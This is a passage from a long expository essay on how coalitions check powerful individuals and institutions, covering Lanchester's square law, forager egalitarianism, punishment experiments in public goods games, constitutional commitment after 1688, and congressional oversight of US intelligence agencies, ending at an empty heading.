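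*Hierarchy in the Forest* puts the number of adult hunters in an average band at about half a dozen. Paul Bingham, a biologist, argued in *Human Uniqueness* (1999) that throwing and other ways of attacking from a distance gave even a group of this size a decisive advantage over one man, because all its members could attack him at once. He used mathematics that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester had developed for modern warfare in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916).

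Suppose n attackers surround one target and can all reach him. They strike n times as often as one attacker would. The target can aim at only one attacker at a time, so each receives 1/n of his blows. These two advantages multiply, so the group's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers.

More formally, let A be the number of attackers still fighting and B the number on the target's side. Let E be the effectiveness of each fighter on the target's side, meaning how fast he can disable opponents compared with an attacker. The attackers lose fighters at the rate E × B and the target's side loses them at the rate A. While the fight lasts, the quantity

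A² − E × B²

stays the same, and the side with the larger term wins. One target against five attackers therefore needs an E of 25 to match them.

If the five have to attack him one at a time, as in a narrow passage, those waiting add nothing to the fight. He then fights five separate duels, A − E × B stays constant, and an effectiveness of 5 is enough to match them. Military analysts call this result Lanchester's linear law and the earlier one his square law.

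The square law also predicts how many fighters the winning side loses. If five attackers fight an equal to the finish, √(25 − 1), or about 4.9, of them remain, so they lose a tenth of a fighter on average. Under the linear law they lose one. If the target is nine times as effective as each attacker, they lose one fighter under the square law, and if he is sixteen times as effective they lose two. Against an equal, each of n attackers has about a 1/(2n²) chance of dying. Boyd et al. assumed the same steep fall in each punisher's loss as n grows in their benchmark case.

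All this takes a lot for granted:

- Every attacker can reach the target throughout the fight, and nobody runs away.
- The attackers are equally effective, and the target can't hit several of them with one blow.
- Both sides see the attack coming. An ambush favours the attackers even more.
- Losses are averages. In a fight among six people, luck can easily outweigh the formula.

The attack on /Twi stopped meeting the first condition almost immediately, when the man who had shot him fled and the others hid. Lanchester's law describes how strong a coalition is once it has formed and holds together, but it doesn't explain why anyone would join.

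### Choosing a target and avoiding a feud

Chimpanzees also form alliances, sometimes against a dominant male. These can bring him down, but another male usually takes his place. Boehm thinks language allowed humans to do better. Members of a band often split up to look for food, so much theft and bullying happens out of sight. Victims have to be able to tell the others who did what, and the others have to be able to judge whether it is true. They also need to agree on which behaviour they won't accept from anyone. Otherwise, a coalition could remove a bully only to have one of its own members take over.

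Richard Wrangham, a primatologist, puts even more weight on language in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). He distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned and happens when the attacker expects to win. Chimpanzees lose their tempers far more quickly than people do, but people are very good at planned killing. According to his execution hypothesis, at least 300,000 years ago men who could talk in private began planning to kill violent, domineering men. Because the men they killed were unusually prone to reactive aggression, that tendency weakened over many generations, and humans became tamer, much as dogs became tamer than wolves.

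Wrangham's evidence for this includes the skulls of early *Homo sapiens*, which have smaller faces and less prominent brows than those of earlier humans. Domesticated animals often differ from their wild relatives in similar ways. The resemblance is suggestive, but faces can shrink for other reasons, and nobody knows how often people in the distant past executed each other. If Wrangham is right, though, killings by coalitions produced some of the gentleness that now looks like good nature and needs no threat to sustain it.

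He also points out that such a coalition can kill people who aren't tyrants. Men who can safely kill a bully can just as safely kill someone who breaks a taboo or refuses to defer to them. Each member is therefore still vulnerable to the group, even when rough parity protects the group from any one member.

According to Boehm, a band also needs near-unanimity before it acts. If a bare majority punishes a man and his supporters defend him, the band splits into factions and the fight does more damage than the original offence. Under Lanchester's law, such a split makes the fight far deadlier. If six of a band's seven equally able hunters attack the seventh together and fight to the finish, they lose less than a tenth of a man on average. If two of the six defend him instead, the remaining four can still expect to win, but they lose more than one of their own while killing all three opponents,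 so more than four of the seven hunters die on average.

Killing a man can provoke his relatives to take revenge, and several peoples found ways around this. In many Inuit cases, a male relative of the condemned man carried out the killing, so that his family had no outsider to take revenge on. The Iliaura of Australia handed over a quarrelsome man, whom people thought strong in magic, to a vengeance party from another group that already had a grievance against them. In societies with feuding clans, a man's clan may be obliged to avenge him, but *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* notes that the clan can put him to death itself without starting a feud. In each case, the man's most likely allies give him up, so the coalition does not have to fight them.

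### How siding with the victim could spread

*On the Evolutionary Origins of the Egalitarian Syndrome* (2012), by the mathematical biologist Sergey Gavrilets, models why a bystander would risk stepping in when a strong man takes food from a weak one. The model starts with a group whose members differ in fighting ability. The strong take resources from the weak and have more offspring as a result, so a steep hierarchy forms.

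But members of a group also compete with each other to leave descendants. When the bully takes a victim's food, he becomes a stronger competitor to everyone else, so even bystanders are better off if the theft fails. The effect is largest in small groups, where one rival's success matters more to the others.

Gavrilets then allowed an inherited tendency to help victims to evolve in his model. The tendency could spread, and inequality within the group fell dramatically, provided that coalitions were highly effective against bullies. The square law describes one way coalitions could be that effective, so his model and Bingham's argument support each other. If helpers had to fight the bully one by one, many more would get hurt and the tendency would spread less easily.

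The model shows that people could have evolved to oppose bullies for selfish reasons, without first caring about equality, but it can't show that they did. It also doesn't entirely remove the second-order free-rider problem. The benefit a bystander gets from stopping a thief shrinks as the group grows, which gives some reason to doubt that the same motive would restrain a ruler of thousands.

### Doubts about the forager past

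Boehm believes that humans lived in egalitarian bands for thousands of generations before farming. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki dispute this in *Human Social Organization During the Late Pleistocene* (2022). They reviewed evidence from 34 regions of the world and found that people without agriculture often lived in larger, more settled and more unequal societies than the standard view describes. The Calusa of Florida, who lived mainly by fishing, had a king who collected tribute. Foragers on the northwest coast of North America had nobles and slaves. Singh and Glowacki also examined 27 archaeological sites from the Middle Stone Age and concluded that this variety probably goes back 130,000 years or more.

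They add that the foragers anthropologists met in the twentieth century may have differed from earlier ones. Farmers and colonists had taken most of the rich coasts and river valleys where foragers might have settled. Those who remained often lived in deserts and forests, and many had long dealt with more powerful neighbours. These conditions may partly explain their equality.

Boehm knew about the Calusa and the peoples of the northwest coast, and treated them as a few exceptions among people who had settled down. He and his critics therefore agree on much of what happened in particular places, but not on how common it was or when it began. Direct evidence could settle this, but there is very little. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* (2000), Boehm accepts that, apart from the size of groups, almost nothing in the archaeological record bears directly on social control. Insults,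 for example, leave no physical trace. Graves at Sunghir in Russia, about 34,000 years old, contain thousands of ivory beads, some buried with children who could hardly have earned them, but even these burials don't prove that anyone gave orders.

Singh and Glowacki's criticism weakens the claim that reverse dominance was the original human condition more than the claim that it works. The !Kung did humble arrogant hunters, however people lived 100,000 years earlier. But if forager societies varied as much as Singh and Glowacki think, a coalition of the weak is only one possible outcome, and it needs conditions that many societies didn't have.

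Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White's *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001) separates dominance, which people get by threatening others, from prestige, which others give freely to someone worth learning from. Mocking a hunter's meat may stop him from giving orders without making him any less admired. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi's *Men's Status and Reproductive Success in 33 Nonindustrial Societies* (2016) found that high-status men had more reproductive success on average, and that the difference was not significantly smaller among foragers than among farmers and herders. So the coalition seems to be better at preventing coercion than at keeping high-status men from gaining an advantage.

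Prestige offers another explanation for why forager leaders are so modest. They may behave well because they want followers, who are free to leave, rather than because they fear punishment. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, since losing followers is a sanction whether or not anyone meant it as punishment. But if the wish for followers is the main reason, a leader's restraint depends more on his need for other people than on their ability to overpower him.

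### What breaks the coalition

Stored wealth can change the balance. Woodburn contrasted foragers who eat what they get within a few days with people who wait for a return on their work, such as those who build fish traps, keep herds or store food for the winter. The second group depends on others to respect claims to property, and its members can't walk away from a bad leader without leaving much of that property behind, so desertion is harder for them than for the Batek.

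Storing food doesn't always produce rulers. The Tolowa and the coastal Yurok of western North America lived in permanent villages and stored food, but *Hierarchy in the Forest* reports that they kept their leaders weak. Nomadic life doesn't guarantee equality either, since some nomadic herders have had strong hierarchies. Stored food gives an ambitious man an opportunity to gain power, but what he does with that opportunity depends on how other people respond.

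A leader with spare food is most dangerous when he uses it to feed men who will fight for him. According to Boehm's 1993 paper, a whole community can readily kill a domineering man so long as he has no bodyguards or loyal police force. A guard makes an ambush harder because he can stay awake while the leader sleeps. When the leader recruits a fighter from the band, the coalition against him also loses one. Loyal kin fight for him without pay, and may continue after he is dead.

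Hobbes noticed that a few people who agree can defeat a larger number who don't. In a band of forty, everyone can find out over a few evenings what everyone else thinks of a bully. A chief with a storehouse and thirty armed men may have far more subjects than supporters, but none of those subjects can be sure how many others would join an attack on him.

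## Punishment between unequal parties in experiments and models

Economists can make one player in a game stronger and watch whether the others still stand up to him, which an anthropologist can't do with a real bully and his neighbours. They usually use a public goods game, played for small sums of money. Four people each receive 20 tokens and decide, without talking, how many to keep and how many to pay into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a contributor gives up 1 token and gets 0.4 back, while the group receives 1.6.

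If nobody contributes, each player finishes with 20 tokens, and if everyone contributes everything, each finishes with 32. But a player who keeps his 20 while the other three contribute all of theirs finishes with 44 and leaves them with 24 each. People typically start by contributing about half of their tokens, then contribute less as the game is repeated. Many experiments therefore add a second stage, in which players see what everyone contributed and can spend tokens to reduce another player's total.

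### The price of punishing

Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, varied how many tokens a player lost for each token others spent on punishing him, and kept everything else the same. A player who keeps all 20 of his tokens gains 12, because contributing them would have returned only 8 to him. To cancel that gain, the others must spend 12 tokens if each destroys one of his, but only 3 if each destroys four.

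The experiment had 120 participants, with 24 in each of five conditions. They played ten periods in fixed groups of four. Players did not learn who had punished them, and their identifying numbers changed every period, so they could not retaliate.

| Damage per token spent | Average contribution, out of 20 | Gave nothing in the last two periods | Gave everything in the last two periods | Average earnings per period |
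|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment possible | 4.7 | 79% | 2% | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 40% | 15% | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 23% | 35% | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 2% | 52% | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 6% | 75% | 28.1 |

Contributions fell over the ten periods when each token spent on punishment did 1 unit of damage, stayed roughly level at 2 and rose at 3 and 4. The weakest punishment left groups slightly poorer than groups that couldn't punish at all, because it reduced their earnings and produced little cooperation. In the published version, Nikiforakis and Normann conclude that punishment below a certain strength can't stop cooperation from decaying. That threshold is uncertain because each condition had only six groups. With the weakest punishment, one group contributed 15.6 tokens on average and another 2.1.

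Players also punished least when punishment was most powerful. They spent 300 tokens on it when each token did 1 unit of damage, and 102 when each did 4. A strong threat rarely had to be carried out, so the number of punishments is a poor guide to how well deterrence works.

A power gap can have the same effect as a low number in the first column. If an agent is so well protected that others must take large losses to hurt it, those others are in the same position as the players who paid one token to destroy one token.

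### When the punished can hit back

Outside the lab, offenders often know who punished them. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a third stage in which players saw how many punishment points each of the others had assigned them and could pay to retaliate. Of the study's 84 participants, 24 stayed in the same groups of four and played ten periods with this rule and ten without any punishment. They contributed 3.5 tokens on average without punishment and 8.4 with punishment and retaliation. Another 12, who could punish without facing retaliation, contributed 14.8. By the final period, average contributions in the groups with retaliation had fallen to 2.7.

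Players retaliated against only 30 percent of the punishments in these groups. But the possibility of retaliation was enough to make people punish less often than in an earlier experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that didn't allow it, even though there were more free riders to punish. Punishment also worked less well. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, 89 percent of those punished then contributed more, compared with 30 percent in these groups.

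In one group, three members contributed everything for most of the game while the fourth never gave more than 13 tokens. The three rarely punished him, and from the seventh period they cut their own contributions sharply. A man in another group bought 77 points of punishment, far more than anyone needed to get the others' attention, but did not raise cooperation.

These results fit the enforcement condition, since retaliation adds to what each enforcer loses by punishing. Nikiforakis suspected that the experiment understates the problem because free riders outside the laboratory are often stronger than the people they exploit. The field experiment in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) gives this some support. Bystanders were no more likely to punish serious violations than minor ones, and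 they worried more about retaliation when the violation was serious.

More time does not seem to solve the problem of retaliation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran a 30-period game in which players could retaliate in many ways. Groups whose members could punish without being punished in return earned more than groups without punishment. Where retaliation was possible, the researchers found no evidence that earnings improved over time relative to groups without punishment.

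Muñoz and Nikiforakis (2023), in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, compared punishment by the victim of an offence with identical punishment by an uninvolved third party. The victim's punishment was 66 percent more likely to provoke retaliation, apparently because people suspected victims of wanting revenge. This is an argument for leaving punishment to judges, though fear of retaliation can deter judges too. In *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014), Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis found that the threat of retaliation made third parties much less willing to punish. Surprisingly, people did not behave more selfishly as a result, so less punishment doesn't always mean more cheating, at least when people meet only once.

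### One strong player and three weaker ones

Players in all these games had equal power to punish one another. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) gave one member of each group of four more power to punish than the other three. They thought this player might enforce cooperation alone, so the others would not have to wait for one another to act. But they also thought he might contribute nothing and set a bad example, because he had less to fear from the others.

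One study compared four set-ups in which players had unequal punishing power with two in which they had equal power, taking account of the group's average punishing power. The unequal groups were as cooperative and efficient as the equal ones. Strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, punished more and earned more.

This is evidence against the idea that any inequality of power undermines cooperation. But the inequality in the experiment stayed well within rough parity. Suppose that for each token spent, the strong player destroys 6 and the other three players destroy 2 each, an average of 3. If he keeps all his tokens, the others can still cancel his gain of 12 by spending 2 tokens apiece. No player could escape punishment altogether. Everyone could also see what the strong player had contributed, and the game had no third stage, so he couldn't use his power to frighten the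 people who might punish him.

Power held by only one side looks less benign. Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2014), in *Hierarchy, coercion and exploitation*, paired senior players with junior players who worked for them and whom they could coerce. The seniors repeatedly tried to exploit the juniors, but succeeded only when the juniors didn't know how their own effort affected the seniors' earnings. This suggests that an information gap can be as harmful as the gap in power.

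Cooperation in these games is harder than it needs to be because the players cannot talk. In *Covenants before the swords* (2021), Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair let people who gained different amounts from cooperation talk, punish one another, or do both. Groups that could do both cooperated most. Groups that had already used punishment were much less likely to reach an agreement later. Political scientists have given a similar explanation of how subjects restrain a king.

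### A ruler and two groups

Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) models a sovereign who faces two groups of citizens, A and B. He can abuse either, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Each group earns 8 a year, and holding office is worth 2 to the sovereign. He can take 3 from A. Resisting costs a group 1, and if both resist, he loses the money and his office.

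| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| He abuses nobody | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| He abuses A and neither resists | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| He abuses A and only A resists | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| He abuses A and only B resists | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| He abuses A and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the ruler takes money only from group A, group B gets 8 by staying out and 7 by joining the resistance, whatever A does. A knows this and doesn't resist alone, so the ruler takes the money. A cautious ruler therefore takes from one group at a time, because taking 3 from both would be riskier. Each group would then get 7 if both resisted and 5 if neither did, so they would have a common interest in removing him, though neither would want to resist alone.

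B may act differently if the game repeats every year. Suppose A will help B in future only if B helps now, and that the ruler will take 3 from B every year once he knows nobody will defend it. Let d be the value to B today of 1 unit of income next year. Helping A costs B 1 now. Refusing costs 3 in every later year, which is worth 3d/(1 − d) today. B should therefore help if

3d/(1 − d) > 1,

which is true whenever d is above one quarter. B doesn't need to care about A at all, only to be moderately patient. A ruler who expects both groups to resist has a choice between 2 and 0, and leaves them alone.

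But the two groups have to agree on what counts as abuse. Group A may call a new tax robbery while group B thinks A is finally paying its share. If B doesn't join A in resisting, A can't tell whether B was selfish or saw nothing wrong. Weingast argues that a constitution can settle this in advance by marking the point at which both groups will act. It works because each group expects the other to treat the same act as a breach, and the ruler knows this. The subjects of a chief with thirty armed men have no agreed point at which to act.

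Weingast's main example is England in the 1680s. Charles II moved against the Whigs with the support of the Tories. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well, and leaders of both parties helped William of Orange replace him in the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed things a king could not do, such as levying taxes without Parliament's consent.

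This result depends on the last row of the table. If the ruler could defeat both groups together, he would still get 5 when both resisted, while A would get 4 and B 7. Neither group would then have a reason to resist, however patient it was and however clearly the constitution was written. Coordination can restrain the ruler only if the groups' combined power at least roughly matches his.

The model also has more than one stable outcome. The ruler may obey the law, or may abuse A forever while B does not intervene, so the model can explain how limited government survives better than it can predict where it will appear. And the limits that two groups agree to defend need not protect anyone else. In a 1998 essay on the United States before the Civil War, Weingast described how equal numbers of free and slave states gave the North and the South each a veto in the Senate. This arrangement helped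 keep the peace between them for decades, but millions of enslaved people had no say in it.

The ruler can also win B's help by sharing what he takes from A. If he takes 3 from A and gives 1 to B, he ends up with 4 and B with 9, which is more than B would get if the ruler obeyed the constitution. But B has to rely on the ruler's promise to keep sharing, and the ruler has little reason to keep it once A is too poor or frightened to help anyone.

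### Why a ruler might want his supporters to be able to depose him

The economist Roger Myerson addressed this problem in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008). A leader who wants a throne needs captains to fight for him. He usually can't pay them beforehand, because the wealth comes with the throne, so he promises to reward them after he wins. But once they have fought, he would rather keep the money.

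Suppose the throne yields 50 a year and a would-be ruler promises each of ten captains 2 a year. If nobody can remove him once he has won, he gains 20 a year by breaking every promise and loses nothing. The captains can see this before the battle, so they stay at home and he never becomes ruler.

In Myerson's model, rivals keep appearing, so even an established ruler will need soldiers again. This gives each captain some protection, because he can refuse to fight next time. But if captains respond only to how the leader treats them personally, a leader with ten captains who cheats one loses only a tenth of his army. Myerson shows that such a leader can credibly recruit only limited support. If the leader can also persuade a cheated captain to start afresh whenever he needs him, he can't recruit anyone.

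A leader does better if his captains belong to a court where they hear how he treats each of them and all ten will abandon him if he cheats one. If he keeps back 2 a year, he could then lose a throne worth 30 a year to him after he has paid everyone. Because the captains can ruin him, they can believe his promises, and he can raise a larger army than a rival who is accountable to nobody. In Myerson's argument, a ruler therefore has a selfish reason to create a coalition that can punish him. The risk is that the captains may also act together against an honest leader.

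This argument holds even if no one outside the court benefits. The captains protect their own rewards and may be content for the ruler to plunder everyone else, as B was.

### The king's credit after 1688

Lenders face much the same problem as Myerson's captains. In 1672, Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million of his debts, many of them to London bankers, who couldn't force him to pay. Earlier Stuart kings had demanded loans from wealthy subjects and repaid them late or not at all. As a result, people were reluctant to lend to the Crown when they had a choice.

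Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) argued that the Crown could borrow far more after the Glorious Revolution because it had lost the power to default at will. Parliament now met regularly and controlled taxes, and kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. The country had also executed one king in 1649 and driven out another in 1688, so a threat to remove a third was credible. Wealthy lenders had influence in Parliament and could expect it to defend them. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on the government's long-term borrowing fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent by 1739.

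Later historians and economists have questioned almost every step. Gregory Clark's *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996) found no sign in returns on land and other private assets that 1688 had made English property more secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh's *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) showed that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades, rising and falling with wars. England was also at war with France for most of the years in which its debt rose sharply, so the government needed to borrow more and was also more able to. According to David Stasavage's *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), lenders trusted the government more when it was run by the Whigs, whose supporters included many of its creditors.

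The criticism weakens the claim that a constitutional settlement made the Crown trustworthy overnight, but it does less to weaken the idea that lenders care whether someone can make a ruler repay them. Stasavage's evidence even supports that idea, because Parliament had the same power to punish a default whoever controlled it, but more reason to use that power when it was full of creditors.

### The value of being punishable

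Thomas Schelling had made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Companies have a legal right to sue and a right to be sued. Although nobody wants to be sued, Schelling explained that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A company that could not be sued would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract with anyone it might harm.

Punishment deters default when the expected loss from it exceeds the gain from defaulting. Suppose a king wants to borrow 100 for a war that will bring him 200, and must repay 110. Defaulting would save him 110. If his lenders can impose an expected loss of more than 110, he will repay, so they lend and he finishes 90 better off. If they can't, they won't lend and he can't fight the war. He should therefore want the sanction to be large and likely before he borrows, but once he has the money he will wish it were small and unlikely,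 so it must be one he can't abolish then.

The king must also want something he can't take by force. Like Gauthier's stronger neighbour, a king who can seize the 100 has no use for a lender's trust. The argument therefore gives powerful parties a reason to accept checks on themselves only while they need others' willing help.

Such help can sometimes restrain a ruler nobody can depose. Philip II of Spain defaulted four times in the sixteenth century and still borrowed enormous sums, mostly from bankers in Genoa. Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2014), found that most of these bankers made money over the long run. They had no parliament to protect them and no army that could threaten Philip, but they acted together. When he stopped paying in 1575, they stopped lending to him and stopped moving money to his army in Flanders. His unpaid soldiers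 mutinied and sacked Antwerp the next year, and in 1577 he settled with the bankers. Their refusal hurt him because he had a war to pay for and nobody else could supply that much money.

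## Legislatures and secret intelligence agencies

The US Congress has a stronger hold over the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) than Genoa's bankers had over Philip II. Congress created the agency by law in 1947, votes on its budget and could abolish it. No spy chief can defeat the state by force. When oversight of intelligence agencies fails, it is usually because legislators don't know what the agencies know.

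When an intelligence agency runs a secret programme, its own officials decide what to report. They brief a few legislators who are cleared to hear it. Those legislators often can't check what they hear with staff, outside experts or colleagues, and they can't discuss it with voters. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford University, told the political scientist Henry Farrell in 2020 that "legislators know only what the executive branch chooses to tell them."

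An agency can keep information from its overseers, or the overseers may learn it but be unable to tell the people whose support they need to act on it.

### Patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to find out what agencies are doing. In a *police patrol*, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work to find violations and discourage new ones. With *fire alarms*, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to inspect an agency's decisions and complain about them, then waits for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz thought fire alarms often served Congress better because outsiders do most of the watching. Congress therefore isn't necessarily neglecting oversight when it does little investigating itself.

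Alarms can add a lot to patrols. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee can closely examine 5 of an agency's 100 programmes each year, so an abusive one has a 5 percent chance of discovery. If 20 outsiders also deal with that programme, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of noticing the abuse and complaining, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If secrecy leaves only one insider who could complain, the chance of discovery by patrol or alarm is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or about 15 percent. In the earlier worked example, even an immediate sanction deterred only if its probability was above 20 percent.

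In *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, Grossman and Simon (2008) explain why Congress receives so few warnings about problems in intelligence agencies. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told them that journalists, interest groups and academics watch almost everything else the federal government does. *Washington Post* reporters, for example, exposed the scandalous conditions at Walter Reed, an army hospital. But few reporters can visit a secret programme. Its employees can complain, but their colleagues tend to regard whistleblowing as a breach of trust, and officials have responded to leaks with investigations and attacks on the leakers' characters.

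Scholars disagree about how much patrolling fills the gap. Grossman and Simon think the intelligence committees mostly react to press reports of failures. Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, counts about 28 years of patrols between 1975 and 2003 and only about three years of investigations set off by an alarm, though he finds that enthusiasm for patrolling varied. But newspaper stories, a terrorist attack or some other public failure prompted every major inquiry on his list. In the 1980s, members of President Reagan's staff secretly funded rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had restricted such aid. When the leaders of the intelligence committees asked about rumours of the operation, the staff denied it existed, and the leaders believed them. A Middle Eastern newspaper helped expose it in 1986.

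### Hoover's files and the Church Committee

Congress did even less patrolling before 1975. Johnson recounts that in 1973 the CIA's director tried to give Senator John Stennis, one of his main overseers, a full account of operations abroad. Stennis replied, "No, no, my boy, don't tell me." Many legislators believed that the Cold War required a secret service with a free hand.

J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in May 1972, serving under eight presidents. Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement at 70. Hoover kept files in his office suite that included damaging information about presidents and members of Congress. William Sullivan, a senior deputy, later said that when the bureau learned something embarrassing about a senator, Hoover would send someone to tell the senator. Sullivan had a grudge, because Hoover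 had forced him out in 1971. But White House tapes from that year record Richard Nixon worrying that Hoover, if dismissed, might bring the president down with him.

Hoover's files gave him an advantage over the coalition of politicians who could have checked him, because he knew far more about them than they knew about him. Any member who moved against him alone risked his own career. The files can't fully explain Hoover's long tenure, since he was also popular and many politicians admired him. FBI officials said that they had come across information about legislators incidentally during other work. They defended the bureau's secret operations against protest groups as a way to prevent violence.

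Hoover never faced a sanction. After his death his secretary destroyed many of his personal files, and in 1976 Congress limited future directors to a single ten-year term.

In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States, which its charter forbade. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate the intelligence agencies and put Frank Church of Idaho in charge. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the Church Committee had up to 150 staff, interviewed about 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents in 16 months. President Ford promised to cooperate. The staff also obtained the "Family Jewels", the CIA's internal list of its own misdeeds.

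The investigators found that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been monitoring messages to and from the United States. They also documented COINTELPRO, an FBI programme to disrupt and discredit groups and people it considered a threat. Its targets included Martin Luther King Jr. and elected officials. Johnson's summary of that period's investigations also lists plots to assassinate foreign leaders and intelligence files on more than a million Americans.

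Critics said the inquiries were damaging the agencies. Their case gained sympathy when gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, in December 1975. The committee's vice-chairman, John Tower, accepted that there had been excesses but warned Congress not to restrict the president unnecessarily. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. A 1978 law created a special court to approve national security wiretaps.

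### Briefings for eight people

The new committees soon had to accept limits on what they would hear. In 1980 President Carter sent a military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, which failed. He had not told the committees beforehand because he feared a leak. Later that year Congress wrote a compromise into law for the most sensitive *covert actions* (secret operations to influence events abroad). The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that in extraordinary circumstances a president may inform only the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

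Congress can't veto a covert action. The CIA can start one with money already in its contingency fund, though Congress can refuse to refill the fund. Since 2010, a president who tells only eight congressional leaders about a covert action has had to give written reasons. Within 180 days, the president must also inform the full intelligence committees or explain why he still can't.

Supporters say this keeps operations safe while involving Congress, and that the eight can object to the president or try to block the money. Critics reply that the eight can't take notes, consult a lawyer or talk to the rest of their committees. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* says the ban on talking to colleagues seems to be a convention, not a binding rule. It also describes a smaller "Gang of Four", which hears about secret intelligence collection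 and has no basis in statute.

At one of these restricted briefings, on July 17, 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller learned that the NSA was listening to Americans' international calls without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that day. In the letter, quoted by Media Matters (2006), he said he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme, much less endorse it, because he couldn't consult staff or counsel. The eavesdropping continued, and the *New York Times* revealed it more than two years later, in December 2005.

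Rockefeller then released his letter. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, answered that senators have real tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools", as The Washington Times (2005) reported. Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have protested to the president or tested how binding the secrecy was. But a minority senator needs other senators' votes to change anything, and Rockefeller could hardly win them without saying what the vote was about. He was in the position of Weingast's group B, but he was not allowed to tell group A that the ruler had done anything.

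### What committee members know

Better briefings would help only members who know what to ask. Former Senator Mike DeWine said that intelligence officials "answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions." Zegart found in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that only 2 of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. Typically, a third or more of the members of the committees that oversee the armed forces have served in the military. Graham estimated that learning the basics took half of a senator's eight-year term on the intelligence committee.

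Her comparison with other committees suggests that intelligence gets less attention on almost every measure.

| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005 | 23 | 77 (Energy and Commerce), 104 (Foreign Affairs) |
| Bills considered per year in the Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | 118 (Foreign Relations), 161 (Banking) |
| Senate members who served ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 15% | 30% (Armed Services), 31% (Banking) |
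| House members who served that long | 5% | 32% (Armed Services), 23% (Banking) |
| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | down 15% | up 59% (Armed Services) |

These counts leave out informal phone calls between staff and agencies, and abuses that officials avoided because they feared a hearing. But nearly all of the more than 80 officials, legislators and staff Zegart interviewed thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

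Zegart blames incentives more than secrecy. Voters rarely reward a legislator for work they can't see, and few interest groups will brief him or fund his campaign because of it. Term limits on the intelligence committees let members move to more useful ones. The limits were officially meant to keep members from growing too close to the agencies, but Congress didn't impose them on the armed services committees, where the same danger exists. The Senate dropped its limit in 2005, while the House kept one. Staff could make up for members' inexperience, but the R Street Institute (2018) noted that House members, unlike senators, had no intelligence staffer of their own. The Government Accountability Office, which audits most of the government for Congress, had been shut out of the CIA for more than forty years when Zegart wrote.

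The split in budget powers also weakens oversight. The intelligence committees recommend budgets, but the appropriations committees provide the money. In 2010 the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of 636 billion dollars, of which intelligence was less than a tenth. One senator said the subcommittee usually dealt with the whole intelligence bill in about twenty minutes. In another case, the estimated price of a spy satellite had risen from 5 billion to 9.5 billion dollars, and it reportedly worked only by day and in clear weather. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice to cancel it, but the appropriators kept funding it.

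Intelligence officials have complaints too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019) describes a widespread belief within the agencies that Congress can't keep secrets and wants information for political attacks. Oversight also takes time. Zegart told Farrell that the Department of Homeland Security spent 66 working years answering Congress in 2009. Officials who expect legislators to misuse information volunteer less of it, which gives legislators more reason to suspect them.

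### Two false answers

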